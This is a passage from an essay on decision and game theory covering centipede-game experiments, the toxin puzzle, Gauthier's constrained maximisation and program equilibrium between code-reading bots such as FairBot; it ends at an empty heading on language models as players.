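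On this reading, Column would be correct, not stubbornly ignoring evidence, if he expected Row to defect after nine cooperative rounds, because the conditions guarantee that she would be rational in the tenth. The subjunctive reading also supplies what Sobel's 1976 argument against teaching needed. But it adds substantially to the ideal, because the players' perfect rationality and full relevant knowledge of each other don't determine what either would be like after a lapse. Sobel is entitled to define hyperrational players so that they would recover at once from any lapse and everyone would know it, and such players do defect in every round. The critics are right that rationality and full information alone don't establish this.

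### People playing the centipede

Real players seldom stop at once. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of people take turns to claim the larger share of a growing pile of money or pass. In their basic version, the pile started at 50 cents and doubled with every pass, for up to four moves. Whoever took the pile got four fifths of it. The first player could therefore take 40 cents at once and leave the other 10. If both always passed, the first player got $6.40 and the second $1.60. Backward induction again tells the first player to take the money immediately, but few did:

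| Move | Share of games that ended here | Share of players taking, if they got this far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 7% |
| Second | 36% | 38% |
| Third | 37% | 65% |
| Fourth | 15% | 75% |
| Nobody took | 5% | |

These figures imply that an average pair earned about $2.14 between them, over four times what two backward inducers would have earned. Across all versions of the experiment, including a longer one and one with higher stakes, the first player took the money at once in only 37 of 662 games.

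McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that the players thought there was a small chance of meeting an altruist. In Sugden's centipede, a few altruists are enough to get half of the games past the first move. Suppose that 5 per cent of people in Row's position always continue, that the rest are maximisers, and that everyone knows this. If no maximiser continued, Column would take anyone who did for an altruist and would continue too, so the maximisers would do better to imitate the altruists. If they all did so, Column would think there was only a 5 per cent chance that he had met an altruist, and he would stop. In equilibrium, just under half of the maximisers continue, so half of all first players do. One in ten of those who continue is an altruist, which makes Column indifferent between continuing and stopping. He continues with probability 0.1, which makes the maximisers indifferent as well.

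EconPort, an online handbook of experimental economics, adds that besides altruism, some people may have been trying out strategies or pressed the wrong key. At the fourth move, a quarter of the players passed and got $1.60 when they could have taken $3.20. No belief about the other player could explain this, because the other player had no moves left.

The experiment can't show what hyperrational players would do. The experimenters controlled the money but not how much each player cared about the other's share, so the dollar amounts may not match the players' true payoffs. They also couldn't give the players common knowledge of rationality. A first player who passes may be making a mistake, or she may be a perfect maximiser with sensible doubts about a stranger, and her move looks the same in both cases. Later experimenters recruited professional chess players, whom they expected to be rational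 and to expect it of each other, but nobody can check that each player knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Sobel stressed in 1993 that backward induction has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players.

Early stopping would not confirm the ideal theory either, because people may have learned over several rounds that their partners take the money, whereas hyperrational players would have worked this out before the first round. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the game with anonymous partners and ten rounds in each treatment, and found that play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster.

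## Promises, intentions and constrained maximisers

Hume's two farmers both lost their harvests because neither could count on the other to return a favour. They might try to solve this with a promise, but Thomas Hobbes had already doubted in 1651 that a promise would be enough. In his case, A can perform a service for B now, at some cost to herself, and B promises to perform one for A later. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the possible results are:

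| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses to help | 1 | 1 |
| A helps, B repays | 2 | 2 |
| A helps, B does not repay | 0 | 3 |

As Sugden presents the argument, A needs to be assured that repaying will be in B's interest when his turn comes. It won't be, because by then B has A's help and gets 3 if he doesn't repay but only 2 if he does. If t is the probability A assigns to B repaying, helping is worth 2t to her and refusing is worth 1, so she helps only if t is above 1/2.

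If A knows that B is a causal maximiser, t is 0, so she refuses and both get 1. If she knows that he keeps promises even at a cost, she helps and both get 2. If B were a maximiser whom A mistook for a promise-keeper, he would get 3, his best outcome, and she would get 0, but transparency rules out that mistake.

Here B would gain by becoming trustworthy, because it would cause A to help him, so a causal maximiser has a good causal reason to want to be trustworthy. In the single prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Row would gain nothing by becoming an unconditional cooperator, since a maximising Column would still defect.

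Threats raise the same difficulty. In Sugden's example, a firm with a market to itself wants a rival to believe that it would respond to competition with a price war. But once the rival has entered, a price war would cost the firm more than sharing the market, so a rival who knows that the firm maximises will ignore the threat.

### The toxin puzzle

B's difficulty may go beyond getting A to believe him. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which being believed is not a problem. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and the money will arrive tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

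You can't plan to intend to drink and then change your mind, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. Nor can you resolve to drink for the sake of the money, because you know tonight that by the afternoon it will either be in your account or not, and drinking will make no difference. You could get round the problem by hiring a killer to shoot you if you didn't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention, but the contract forbids such arrangements.

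Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself, rather than an inner command that we can give ourselves at will. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it isn't a reason to drink it. We cannot form an intention just because we would be rewarded for having it, and the same is true of beliefs.

Sugden imagines the billionaire making this offer to two people, rational Rachael and irrational Irene. If the million is worth 100 to each of them and the illness is worth −1, Rachael gets 0, because she can't form the intention. Irene believes that having intended to do something is a sufficient reason to do it, so she sincerely intends to drink, wins the money, drinks and ends up with 99. Rachael tells Irene that drinking is irrational, and Irene asks why Rachael isn't rich.

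Part of Lewis's answer to that question works here too. On the afternoon, Irene took 99 when she could have had 100. Rachael took 0 when her only alternative was −1, so she made the better choice from worse options. But Rachael heard the offer before anything was settled, whereas in Newcomb's problem the million is already in the box or missing when the chooser arrives. Anyone who could form the intention would have got the money, and Rachael's rationality prevented her from forming it.

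B is in the same position as Rachael. Even if A could read his mind perfectly, B could not intend to repay her, because he knows he will have no reason to repay once she has helped.

### Constrained maximisation

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them. Gauthier (1986) answered the Foole in *Morals by agreement* by comparing constrained maximisers with straightforward maximisers, who, like causal maximisers, always maximise their own utility.

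According to MacIntosh, a constrained maximiser cooperates if universal cooperation would leave her no worse off than universal defection, her share of the benefits would be at least fair, and she expects, given how the others are disposed, to do better by cooperating than she would under universal defection. Otherwise she maximises in the ordinary way. Sugden describes ordinary maximising as Gauthier's default, with constraint reserved roughly for situations where maximising would leave everyone worse off than they need be.

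Suppose first that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. In a single prisoner's dilemma, two constrained maximisers cooperate and get 2 each. A constrained maximiser who meets a causal maximiser defects, and both get 1, as two causal maximisers would. So a constrained maximiser does better than a causal maximiser when her partner is constrained, and equally well when he isn't. In Hobbes's exchange, a constrained B would repay, A would know this, and both would get 2.

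### When constraint pays

People's dispositions are not fully visible, so Gauthier also considers people who are "translucent". *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) explains that people are translucent when others have a reasonably good chance of telling what type of decision-maker they are. Someone who is constrained is then more likely to be taken for constrained than someone who is not, and so gets more chances to cooperate. She may also cooperate with a causal maximiser by mistake.

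Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a causal maximiser for a constrained one. Two constrained maximisers get 2 each if they recognise each other and otherwise 1 each. When a causal maximiser deceives a constrained one, he gets 3 and she gets 0, and if he fails to deceive her, both get 1. The expected payoffs are

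constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

causal maximiser: 1 + 2rq.

Constraint therefore pays if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

In a population that is half constrained, mutual recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. Suppose that p is 2/3 and q is 1/5, a ratio of 3.33:

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser gets | Causal maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
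| 1/2 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 3/4 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

With these chances, constrained maximisers do better than causal maximisers only if they make up more than about 43 per cent of the population. The first constrained maximiser in a population of causal maximisers would get 0.8, while each of the others would get 1. If everybody were constrained, each would get 1.67. If constrained maximisers recognised each other no more often than they mistook causal maximisers for their own kind, they would never do better than causal maximisers.

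The calculation assumes that when two constrained maximisers fail to recognise each other, both defect. But one might recognise the other and cooperate, while the other fails to recognise her and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, corrects Gauthier's argument to allow for such accidental exploitation. With the payoffs used here, these accidents help constrained maximisers on average. Each is as likely to exploit as to be exploited, and the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5, which is more than the 1 each would get if both defected.

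Franssen's other objection is more serious. He thinks the argument may apply only to one person entering a population that follows fixed rules, and the calculation does treat r as fixed. If everyone were choosing a disposition at once, each would have reason to choose constraint only if she expected enough others to choose it. They would then face the problem of tending the fire again, this time choosing dispositions instead of acts.

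In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (1993) rejects Gauthier's argument that constraint is best for every transparent agent. One of his examples is a three-player prisoner's dilemma with Row, Column and Level. Row and Column are constrained, and each gets 3 if they cooperate while Level defects. If Row became a causal maximiser, he would defect. Column would then get only 1 by cooperating alone, so he would defect too, and all three would get 2. So constraint is better for Row and, by the same reasoning, for Column.

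Becoming constrained isn't better for Level. Sobel's figures fit a game in which each player starts with 2 and can pay 3 to give everyone, including himself, 2. Level gets 6 by letting the other two pay, and would get 5 if he became constrained and joined in. He also does better than they do, even though everyone knows he is unconstrained. This depends on Row and Column being willing to cooperate while Level takes advantage of them. Both still gain by cooperating, although Gauthier thought that cooperative arrangements would break down if they did not exclude maximisers. Sobel (1996), in *Must Constrained Maximizers Be Uncharitable?*, points out that nothing in Gauthier's official definition requires constrained players to exclude maximisers.

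The fairness condition causes trouble too. Gauthier's constrained maximiser refuses to cooperate for less than a fair share, which is meant to discourage people from demanding more. Koons discusses Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that someone who accepts unfair terms gets more chances to cooperate while still benefiting from other people's refusals. In Koons's illustration, two people get 2 each if both refuse unfair terms and 1 each if both accept them. If only one refuses, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Choosing whether to help keep cooperation fair by refusing unfair terms is therefore another prisoner's dilemma.

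Koons's remedy is to refuse to cooperate with people who accept unfair terms, with anyone willing to cooperate with such people, and so on. In a four-person example, he finds that this policy changes the payoffs for two of the players to 3 each if both refuse unfair terms and 2 each if both accept them. If only one refuses, she gets 0 and the other gets 1. Both refusing is now an equilibrium, but so is both accepting. Koons thinks the two players would clearly choose the better equilibrium, as Gauthier's principle of coordination would also recommend. But as in the fire game, the players' rationality gives them no reason to expect this of each other.

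### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even if B benefits from being a constrained maximiser, it doesn't follow that he acts rationally when he repays A. To show that he does, Gauthier adds the principle that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. On this principle, since B was rational to become a constrained maximiser, he is also rational to act like one, even though he could get 3 instead of 2 by not repaying A.

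MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, turns this principle against Gauthier. B's constrained disposition got him A's help, but once she has helped, keeping it would get him 2, and replacing it with the disposition to maximise would get him 3. If dispositions are rational when adopting them benefits the agent, B should now become a maximiser, and by Gauthier's principle he would then be rational not to repay. A could foresee this, so she would not help him.

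Gauthier could avoid this result by making the disposition permanent. Before A decides, B would have good reason to want a permanent disposition, because a temporary one would give A no assurance. But MacIntosh argues that this only explains why B repays, without making repaying rational, and that B has "rationally causally configured" himself to behave irrationally.

MacIntosh prefers to understand constraint as a change in what someone wants. Suppose B comes to value cooperating with similar people for its own sake, enough to add 1.5 to the value of repaying A. Repaying is then worth 3.5 to him and not repaying is worth 3, so he repays voluntarily and rationally. But he is now an unconstrained maximiser with different preferences.

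Sobel rejects the assumption behind Gauthier's principle, that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if having or adopting it is beneficial. He makes a similar point about preferences. Someone might be sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. She would benefit from no longer wanting wealth, but Sobel considers her desire rational if she would still have it after thinking as hard as she could about what wealth is and what it makes possible.

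Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in 1984. Sugden reports that Parfit calls a theory of rationality self-effacing if it recommends that we believe some other theory if we can. Before midnight, Rachael's theory recommends that she try to convince herself that it will be rational to drink the toxin. If she succeeds, she gets 99 instead of 0. If she fails, she hasn't been irrational, because she has done everything she could to achieve her ends. Either way, her original theory may still be correct. Similarly, if the billionaire were paying people to believe that the earth is flat, they would have the same kind of reason to acquire that belief, even though it is false.

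A defender of Gauthier might reply that the shape of the earth doesn't depend on which beliefs are useful, whereas a theory of practical rationality is supposed to be about achieving one's ends. This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't establish Gauthier's principle. If we judge acts by how well they achieve the agent's ends, B still achieves less by repaying than by not repaying. We can consistently say that B was wise to become a constrained maximiser and that he acts irrationally when he repays.

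### How a maximiser can bind herself

Sobel also denies that someone has to stop being a maximiser to get the benefits of constraint. His 1975 paper set out conditions under which ordinary maximisers could avoid their problems as surely and easily as constrained ones could. He returned to the subject in a later essay, "Useful Intentions", which *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff 2002) examines in detail. In Sobel's example, someone offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. He pays at once and doesn't care whether you later hand it over. Unless your intention changes something, you will have no reason to go to the trouble of handing him the pencil.

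Sobel describes three ways for a rational agent to form such an intention. She might be able to make an irrevocable decision, which would leave her unable to do anything else when the time came. She might value being steadfast, so that deciding to do something gave her a new reason to do it. Or she might be able to commit herself in a way that would make it difficult to back out, or leave her worse off if she did.

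In Hobbes's exchange, B needs to value keeping his word at more than 1, or to attach a penalty of more than 1 to breaking it. A then helps him and he repays her. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, he would get 1.5 by breaking his word and 2 by keeping it. He never incurs the penalty, so both get 2, as they would if he were a constrained maximiser. Kavka excludes this solution from his puzzle by stipulating that you are not one of the "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves.

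Mintoff objects that an irrevocable decision of the kind Sobel describes would not be an intention. Sobel compares such a decision to handcuffing oneself to the stove to avoid answering the door, but someone in handcuffs may struggle to get free and can't reconsider if she finds she has made a mistake. This could matter in the toxin puzzle, where the scanner detects intentions rather than an inability to do otherwise. It matters much less in Hobbes's exchange, because if A can see that B will have to repay her, she has no reason to care whether he intends to.

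Mintoff also argues that valuing steadfastness can be irrational. Suppose that two roads to San Francisco seem equally good and you decide on one. You then learn that the other has become slightly faster. You would have chosen it had you known this earlier, and switching now has no drawbacks. But if you value sticking to your decision more than the time saved, you will stay on the slower road. Sobel could reply that someone who values steadfastness this much is not making a mistake, or that a sensible person would value it only while she had learned nothing new. The second reply seems better, and it would still allow B to return A's help, because that help is not a surprise to him.

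Mintoff is right, more generally, that rationality does not guarantee that a person can make irrevocable decisions, any more than it guarantees that her desires will come true. On Sobel's own view, rationality requires her beliefs and preferences to fit together in certain ways. So Sobel's three ways show that perfectly rational causal maximisers can sometimes be resolute, but some may be able to when others are not. One who values steadfastness gets 2 from the exchange, while one who values only the original payoffs gets 1, although neither reasons better.

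### Waiting for the other to cooperate

Constrained maximisers would be easy to exploit if they kept agreements regardless of what they expected others to do. But if they keep agreements only when they expect everyone else to, each may wait for the other, as Sobel suspected. If Row and Column agree to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, Row will cooperate if she expects Column to, and Column will cooperate if he expects Row to, but neither yet has a reason to expect this.

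Row does not want to exploit Column, so she is not tempted to defect if he will cooperate. But if he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability x, cooperating is worth 2x to her, which is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection only if x is above 1/2. Constraint turns the dilemma into something like the fire game, in which both may cooperate and get 2 or both may defect and get 1. When cooperation requires a lottery, they also face the regress over which lottery to use.

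This problem arises when each person has to act without seeing what the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. It does not arise in Hobbes's exchange, because B sees whether A has helped before he has to decide. A needs only to know what sort of person B is.

Maximisers who disvalue breaking their word may do better here. Suppose Row and Column each subtract 1.5 from the value of defecting, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, defecting is now worth 1.5 and cooperating 2. Against a defector, defecting is worth −0.5 and cooperating 0. Cooperating is strictly dominant, so both cooperate without having to predict each other, and both get 2. This works like the penalties in the fire game, except that the players impose the penalty on themselves.

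The two maximisers still need a safe way to bind themselves, because if only Row did so, she would cooperate and get 0. One solution is for Row to go first and attach a penalty to her own defection that applies only if Column then binds himself too. If Column can see this, he binds himself, because he gets 2 by doing so and 1 by refusing. So two maximisers who can bind themselves visibly and conditionally, in a fixed order, do better than constrained maximisers who are stuck waiting for each other, but no better than constrained maximisers who already expect cooperation.

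### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen gives intentions a more direct role. As Sugden explains, McClennen's resolute person makes plans on the assumption that she will carry them out. Unless something unforeseen happens, she does so without repeatedly asking whether another act would now be better. McClennen judges a way of choosing by how well it promotes the ends of the person who uses it. By that standard, resolute choice beats ordinary maximising in the toxin puzzle, where a resolute person gets 99 and a maximiser gets 0.

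Sugden doubts that Rachael can become resolute in order to get the best outcome. Suppose that she does, and that the money arrives. She can now have 100 by pouring the toxin away or 99 by drinking it, so the aim that led her to make the resolution is now a reason to break it, and she could foresee this before midnight. Irene succeeds because the results are not her reason for carrying out her intentions. Sugden calls this a stalemate, because Irene's procedure is better by Rachael's standard, but Rachael cannot use it as long as she accepts that standard.

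Sugden suggests asking instead whether there is anything irrational about simply being resolute. On his Humean view of reason, we cannot criticise Irene for wanting to carry out her past intentions. This brings her close to Sobel's second kind of maximiser, who values steadfastness. Sobel can agree that she is rational to drink the toxin if she values carrying out her intention more than avoiding a day's illness, but he doesn't accept that the intention makes drinking rational without that preference. Mintoff quotes Sobel's complaint that on Gauthier's view adopting an intention makes the act rational "just like that".

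By 1994 Gauthier was defending a more limited principle. In a passage Mintoff quotes, he held that it is rational to carry out a commitment as long as one expects to end up better off than if one had never made it. B passes this test when he repays A, since he gets 2 and would have got 1 without the commitment. So does somebody who drinks the toxin and gets 99 instead of 0.

Failed threats do not pass this test. Suppose the firm in Sugden's example gets 1 by sharing the market with its rival and −1 from a price war. If the rival enters despite the threat, carrying it out leaves the firm with −1, but the firm would have had 1 if it had never made the threat. The earlier principle could have justified the price war if the disposition to start one had been likely enough to keep rivals away. The newer principle avoids this unattractive result, but it still requires B to choose 2 when he could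 have 3, so it doesn't answer Sobel's objection.

### Rules that other people can see

Instead of making a commitment for each occasion, people can follow a general rule. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, use a model in which each player first decides which games to treat alike, and the other player can see this decision. In their first example, chance picks one of two games with equal probability:

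| | Both cooperate | One defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 9 each | Defector 9.5, cooperator 0 | 1 each |
| **Stag hunt** | 9 each | Defector 8.5, cooperator 0 | 1 each |

Players who maximise case by case defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1. They get at most 9 in the stag hunt, so they average at most 5. Suppose instead that both players treat the two games as one and cooperate in it, but would defect if they saw that the other was telling the games apart. They then get 9 each.

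Neither player can gain by departing from this pattern. If Row treats the games alike and defects in both while Column cooperates, she averages (9.5 + 8.5)/2 = 9, the same as before. If she starts to tell them apart, Column sees this and defects in both, so Row gets no more than 1. But if Column could not see the change, Row could defect only in the prisoner's dilemma and average (9.5 + 9)/2 = 9.25. Heller and Winter find that if players cannot see each other's rules at all, only case-by-case maximising survives in equilibrium.

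Visible rules don't always help. Heller and Winter prove that if every game that might come up has an outcome that is best for both players, case-by-case maximisers have an equilibrium that is better for both than any in which someone fails to maximise in some game. If the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, any equilibrium in which someone follows a rule that sometimes fails to maximise gives both players the same expected payoffs as case-by-case play. It also stops being an equilibrium if there is even a very small chance that a player's rule will go unseen.

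Row gains in the first example only because she cannot tell the games apart once she has adopted the rule. If she could, she would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Heller and Winter interpret such rules as the stable result of social learning, not of deliberate reasoning. They suggest that a shop may be following one when it refuses a late return because of its policy, even in exceptional circumstances. A hyperrational player always knows which game she is playing. To gain as Row does, she would have to bind herself to the rule in one of the ways Sobel describes, and the other player would have to see that she had done so, as he might if her disposition were written in code.

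## Programs that read each other's code

If a player's disposition is written in code, another player's program can read it and respond. Suppose Row and Column each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. The players submit their programs without seeing each other's and cannot change them afterwards.

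In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In his main example, a program compares its own text with that of the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. This is possible because a computer can both run a program and compare its text with other texts.

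If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects and Row gets at most 1. So neither player gains by changing programs, even though cooperating is a strictly dominated act in the dilemma itself. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), three earlier writers had described the same program, the first in 1984.

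### Many equilibria and few copies

Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare texts can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold her down to, which is 1 in the dilemma. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan's (2026) interview with the computer scientist, gives an example. Row's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and Column's always cooperates, so Row gets 2.4 on average and Column gets 1.2. Column has no reason to submit a different program, because Row's would then defect and he would get at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

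The players therefore have to coordinate on an outcome, as in the fire game. Even if both want mutual cooperation, they also have to write identical programs. Both will defect if one program has an extra space or states the same rule in different words, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same one.

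In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but she would have to work out in advance which ones to include. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work this out itself.

### Simulation without end

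An obvious approach is to look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. Row's program could run Column's, see how it would respond to hers, and make the same move. It would cooperate with a program that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. If Column could read Row's program before choosing his own, he would submit one that cooperates, because he would get 2 instead of 1.

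If both players submit this program, Row's program has to run Column's before it can move. Column's program starts by running Row's, which starts by running Column's again, and so on. No simulation ever finishes, so neither program ever cooperates or defects. Their instructions are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting, but the computation never reaches either result. The players in Sobel's game with no stable choice lacked a reason to prefer one act but could still pick one, whereas these two programs cannot act at all.

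The rules of the game have to deal with programs that might never finish. Tennenholtz used a programming language without loops, in which every program always finishes. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows programs that never finish but suggests treating them as if they had defected. Under that rule, two players whose programs never finished would get 1 each, even if both programs were set to return cooperation.

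### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the simulation with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each has to establish something about the other first, which would seem to lead to the same regress as before. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can do arithmetic and describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

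By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the conditional seems to mean only that the system's proofs are reliable, and one might expect a good system to prove that about every statement.

Suppose that Row and Column both submit versions of FairBot, and let J be the statement that both programs cooperate.

1. If J is provable, then it is also provable that Row's program cooperates, and that Column's does.
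2. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. So if J is provable, both cooperate, which means that J is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove them. It can therefore prove "if J is provable, then J is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove J.

Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on their exact wording, so the players can write them in different programming languages.

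The outcome also depends on which act requires a proof. If both programs instead searched for a proof that the other would defect, defected if they found one, and otherwise cooperated, the same four steps would show that both defect. As Oesterheld points out in the interview, the argument works regardless of which act is better for the players, so they have to write programs that look for a proof that the other will take the better one.

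FairBot, as defined, can't be run as a program, because no procedure can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. A real program has to stop searching eventually. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two programs of this kind still cooperate if each considers every proof up to some sufficiently large length, even if their limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory of these limited programs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

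A later variant searches for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates then the other program will too. This is easy to prove about an exact copy, because the two halves of the conditional are then equivalent. The variant resembles Hofstadter's superrational player, but it doesn't show that Hofstadter was right. It proves only that it won't cooperate while the other program defects, which Sobel could accept about two perfect reasoners, and it acts on this proof because its author programmed it to.

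FairBot has one obvious weakness, which is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. (For this second proof it needs a slightly stronger system, which assumes that the first is consistent.)

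Barasz and colleagues argue that it isn't harsh to exploit a program that cooperates with everyone. They give the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker, but it didn't, so she could say it cooperated with her. Nobody would think she ought to repay it by infecting her friends. Still, PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. No program could be, because somebody can always write an opponent that cooperates with every other program and defects against that one.

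### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Robust program equilibrium* that simulation can also work. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright. The program that was running it then cooperates too, and so does every program further up the chain, so both players' programs always cooperate.

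There are exactly n nested simulations if the programs simulate n times in a row and then stop, which has probability (1 − ε)^n × ε. The expected number is

(1 − ε)/ε.

If ε is 0.1, Row's program starts a chain of 9 simulations on average, and there is about an 11 per cent chance of more than 20. If ε is 0.01, the average is 99.

A larger ε saves computing time but gives defectors a higher payoff. A program that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. With ε at 0.1, it averages 1.2 and the simulating program averages 0.9. Defecting becomes more profitable than mutual cooperation only if ε is above 1/2, so two simulating programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is no higher than that. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated dilemmas that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat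 also loses a little to a defector in the first round.

With three players the method can break down, because each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*). If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, and after ten generations about 357 simulations are running on average.

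For two players, the different repairs work well together. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves that his simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program is certain to as well, so Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate. Both also cooperate with the variant that searches for a proof of the conditional, and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates a small chance of cooperating outright. Row and Column therefore don't have to agree on a text or even a method, as long as each submits one of these four programs. None of the four gets cooperation from Tennenholtz's program.

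### What a causal maximiser would submit

Row's choice of program affects what Column's program does, so a causal maximiser takes this into account. Suppose she is choosing between the simulating program, with ε at 0.1, and a program that always defects. She thinks that Column has submitted one of the same two. Her payoffs are:

| Row submits | Column's program simulates | Column's program always defects |
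|---|---|---|
| **Simulating program** | 2 | 0.9 |
| **Program that always defects** | 1.2 | 1 |

If s is her probability that Column's program simulates, the simulating program is worth 0.9 + 1.1s to her and the other program is worth 1 + 0.2s, so she submits the simulating program if s is above 1/9. In the fire game, she would tend only if she was more than 2/3 confident that Column would too.

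FairBot is safer still, because it gets 1 against a program that always defects, the same as defecting would. If Column has submitted either FairBot or a program that always defects, Row should submit FairBot as long as she thinks there is any chance that he chose it. If she is certain that his program always defects, she is indifferent between the two. Hyperrational players could therefore still be stuck in the worse equilibrium if each correctly expected the other to submit a program that always defects.

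Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, suggests ruling out this equilibrium with a stability test in which players choose mistaken programs with small probability, and worse mistakes with even smaller probability. She expects mutual defection to fail the test, but some poor equilibria to pass it. For example, two identical programs might cooperate with exact copies of themselves half of the time and always defect against other programs. Each player would get 1.5, and neither could gain by changing programs.

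Sobel's objection that Column would not have foreseen a mistake by Row doesn't apply here, because Column's program would read whatever program Row submitted, even by mistake, and could respond to it. Fourny points out that a program equilibrium doesn't require the programs to match in other possible worlds, whereas his own theory of perfect prediction does. This helps a causal maximiser, because she can suppose that Column's program would have stayed the same if she had submitted a different one, and still find that cooperating is better for her.

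The result changes if Row's program does the maximising, by reading Column's program and then choosing the act with the greatest causal expected value. Both texts are fixed by then, so its choice cannot change what Column's program has read, and it defects as any causal maximiser would in the ordinary dilemma. Because it defects, FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates and would defect too, so both players would get 1.

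A causal maximiser can therefore do better by submitting a program that is not a causal maximiser. Kosoy similarly expects an agent who follows causal decision theory to defect in the dilemma, but to rewrite itself if it has the chance. It has to do so early enough, which in Newcomb's problem means before the predictor examines it, because a later rewrite can't affect whether the million is in the box.

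Row gains by becoming trustworthy, as B does in Hobbes's exchange, but unlike B she can't renege later, because submitting a program is an irrevocable decision of the kind Sobel described. FairBot also avoids the standstill that could arise if constrained maximisers each waited for the other to cooperate.

### Players who may notice a change

People can't read each other's source code, but they may notice when someone changes her mind. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players who believe that if they switched strategies, the others might switch too. Suppose that Row and Column both plan to cooperate. If Row switched to defecting, there would be a probability d that Column would notice and defect as well. Defecting is then worth

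3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d,

and cooperating is worth 2. Row keeps to the plan if d is above 1/2.

Halpern and Pass replace common knowledge of rationality with the condition that everyone is rational, everyone believes the others would still be rational if she switched strategies, and so on. They prove that players who meet this condition may choose any strategy that survives repeated rounds of elimination, where each round removes only strategies whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives at best 2 and defecting gives at worst 1, so cooperating survives. Defecting also survives, so the theory allows cooperation but doesn't predict it.

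If Row is a causal maximiser, the chance that Column would also switch should matter to her only if her switch would cause his, for example because he would see the change of mind in her face before he acted. If they merely think alike, she should defect.

Duclaux and colleagues study a case between these players and programs that read each other perfectly. Each program receives probabilities for which program the other player has submitted. These may identify the program exactly, narrow it down, or reveal nothing, in which case the players play the ordinary game. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, giving the programs more information increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs spread through a population.

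### Language models as players

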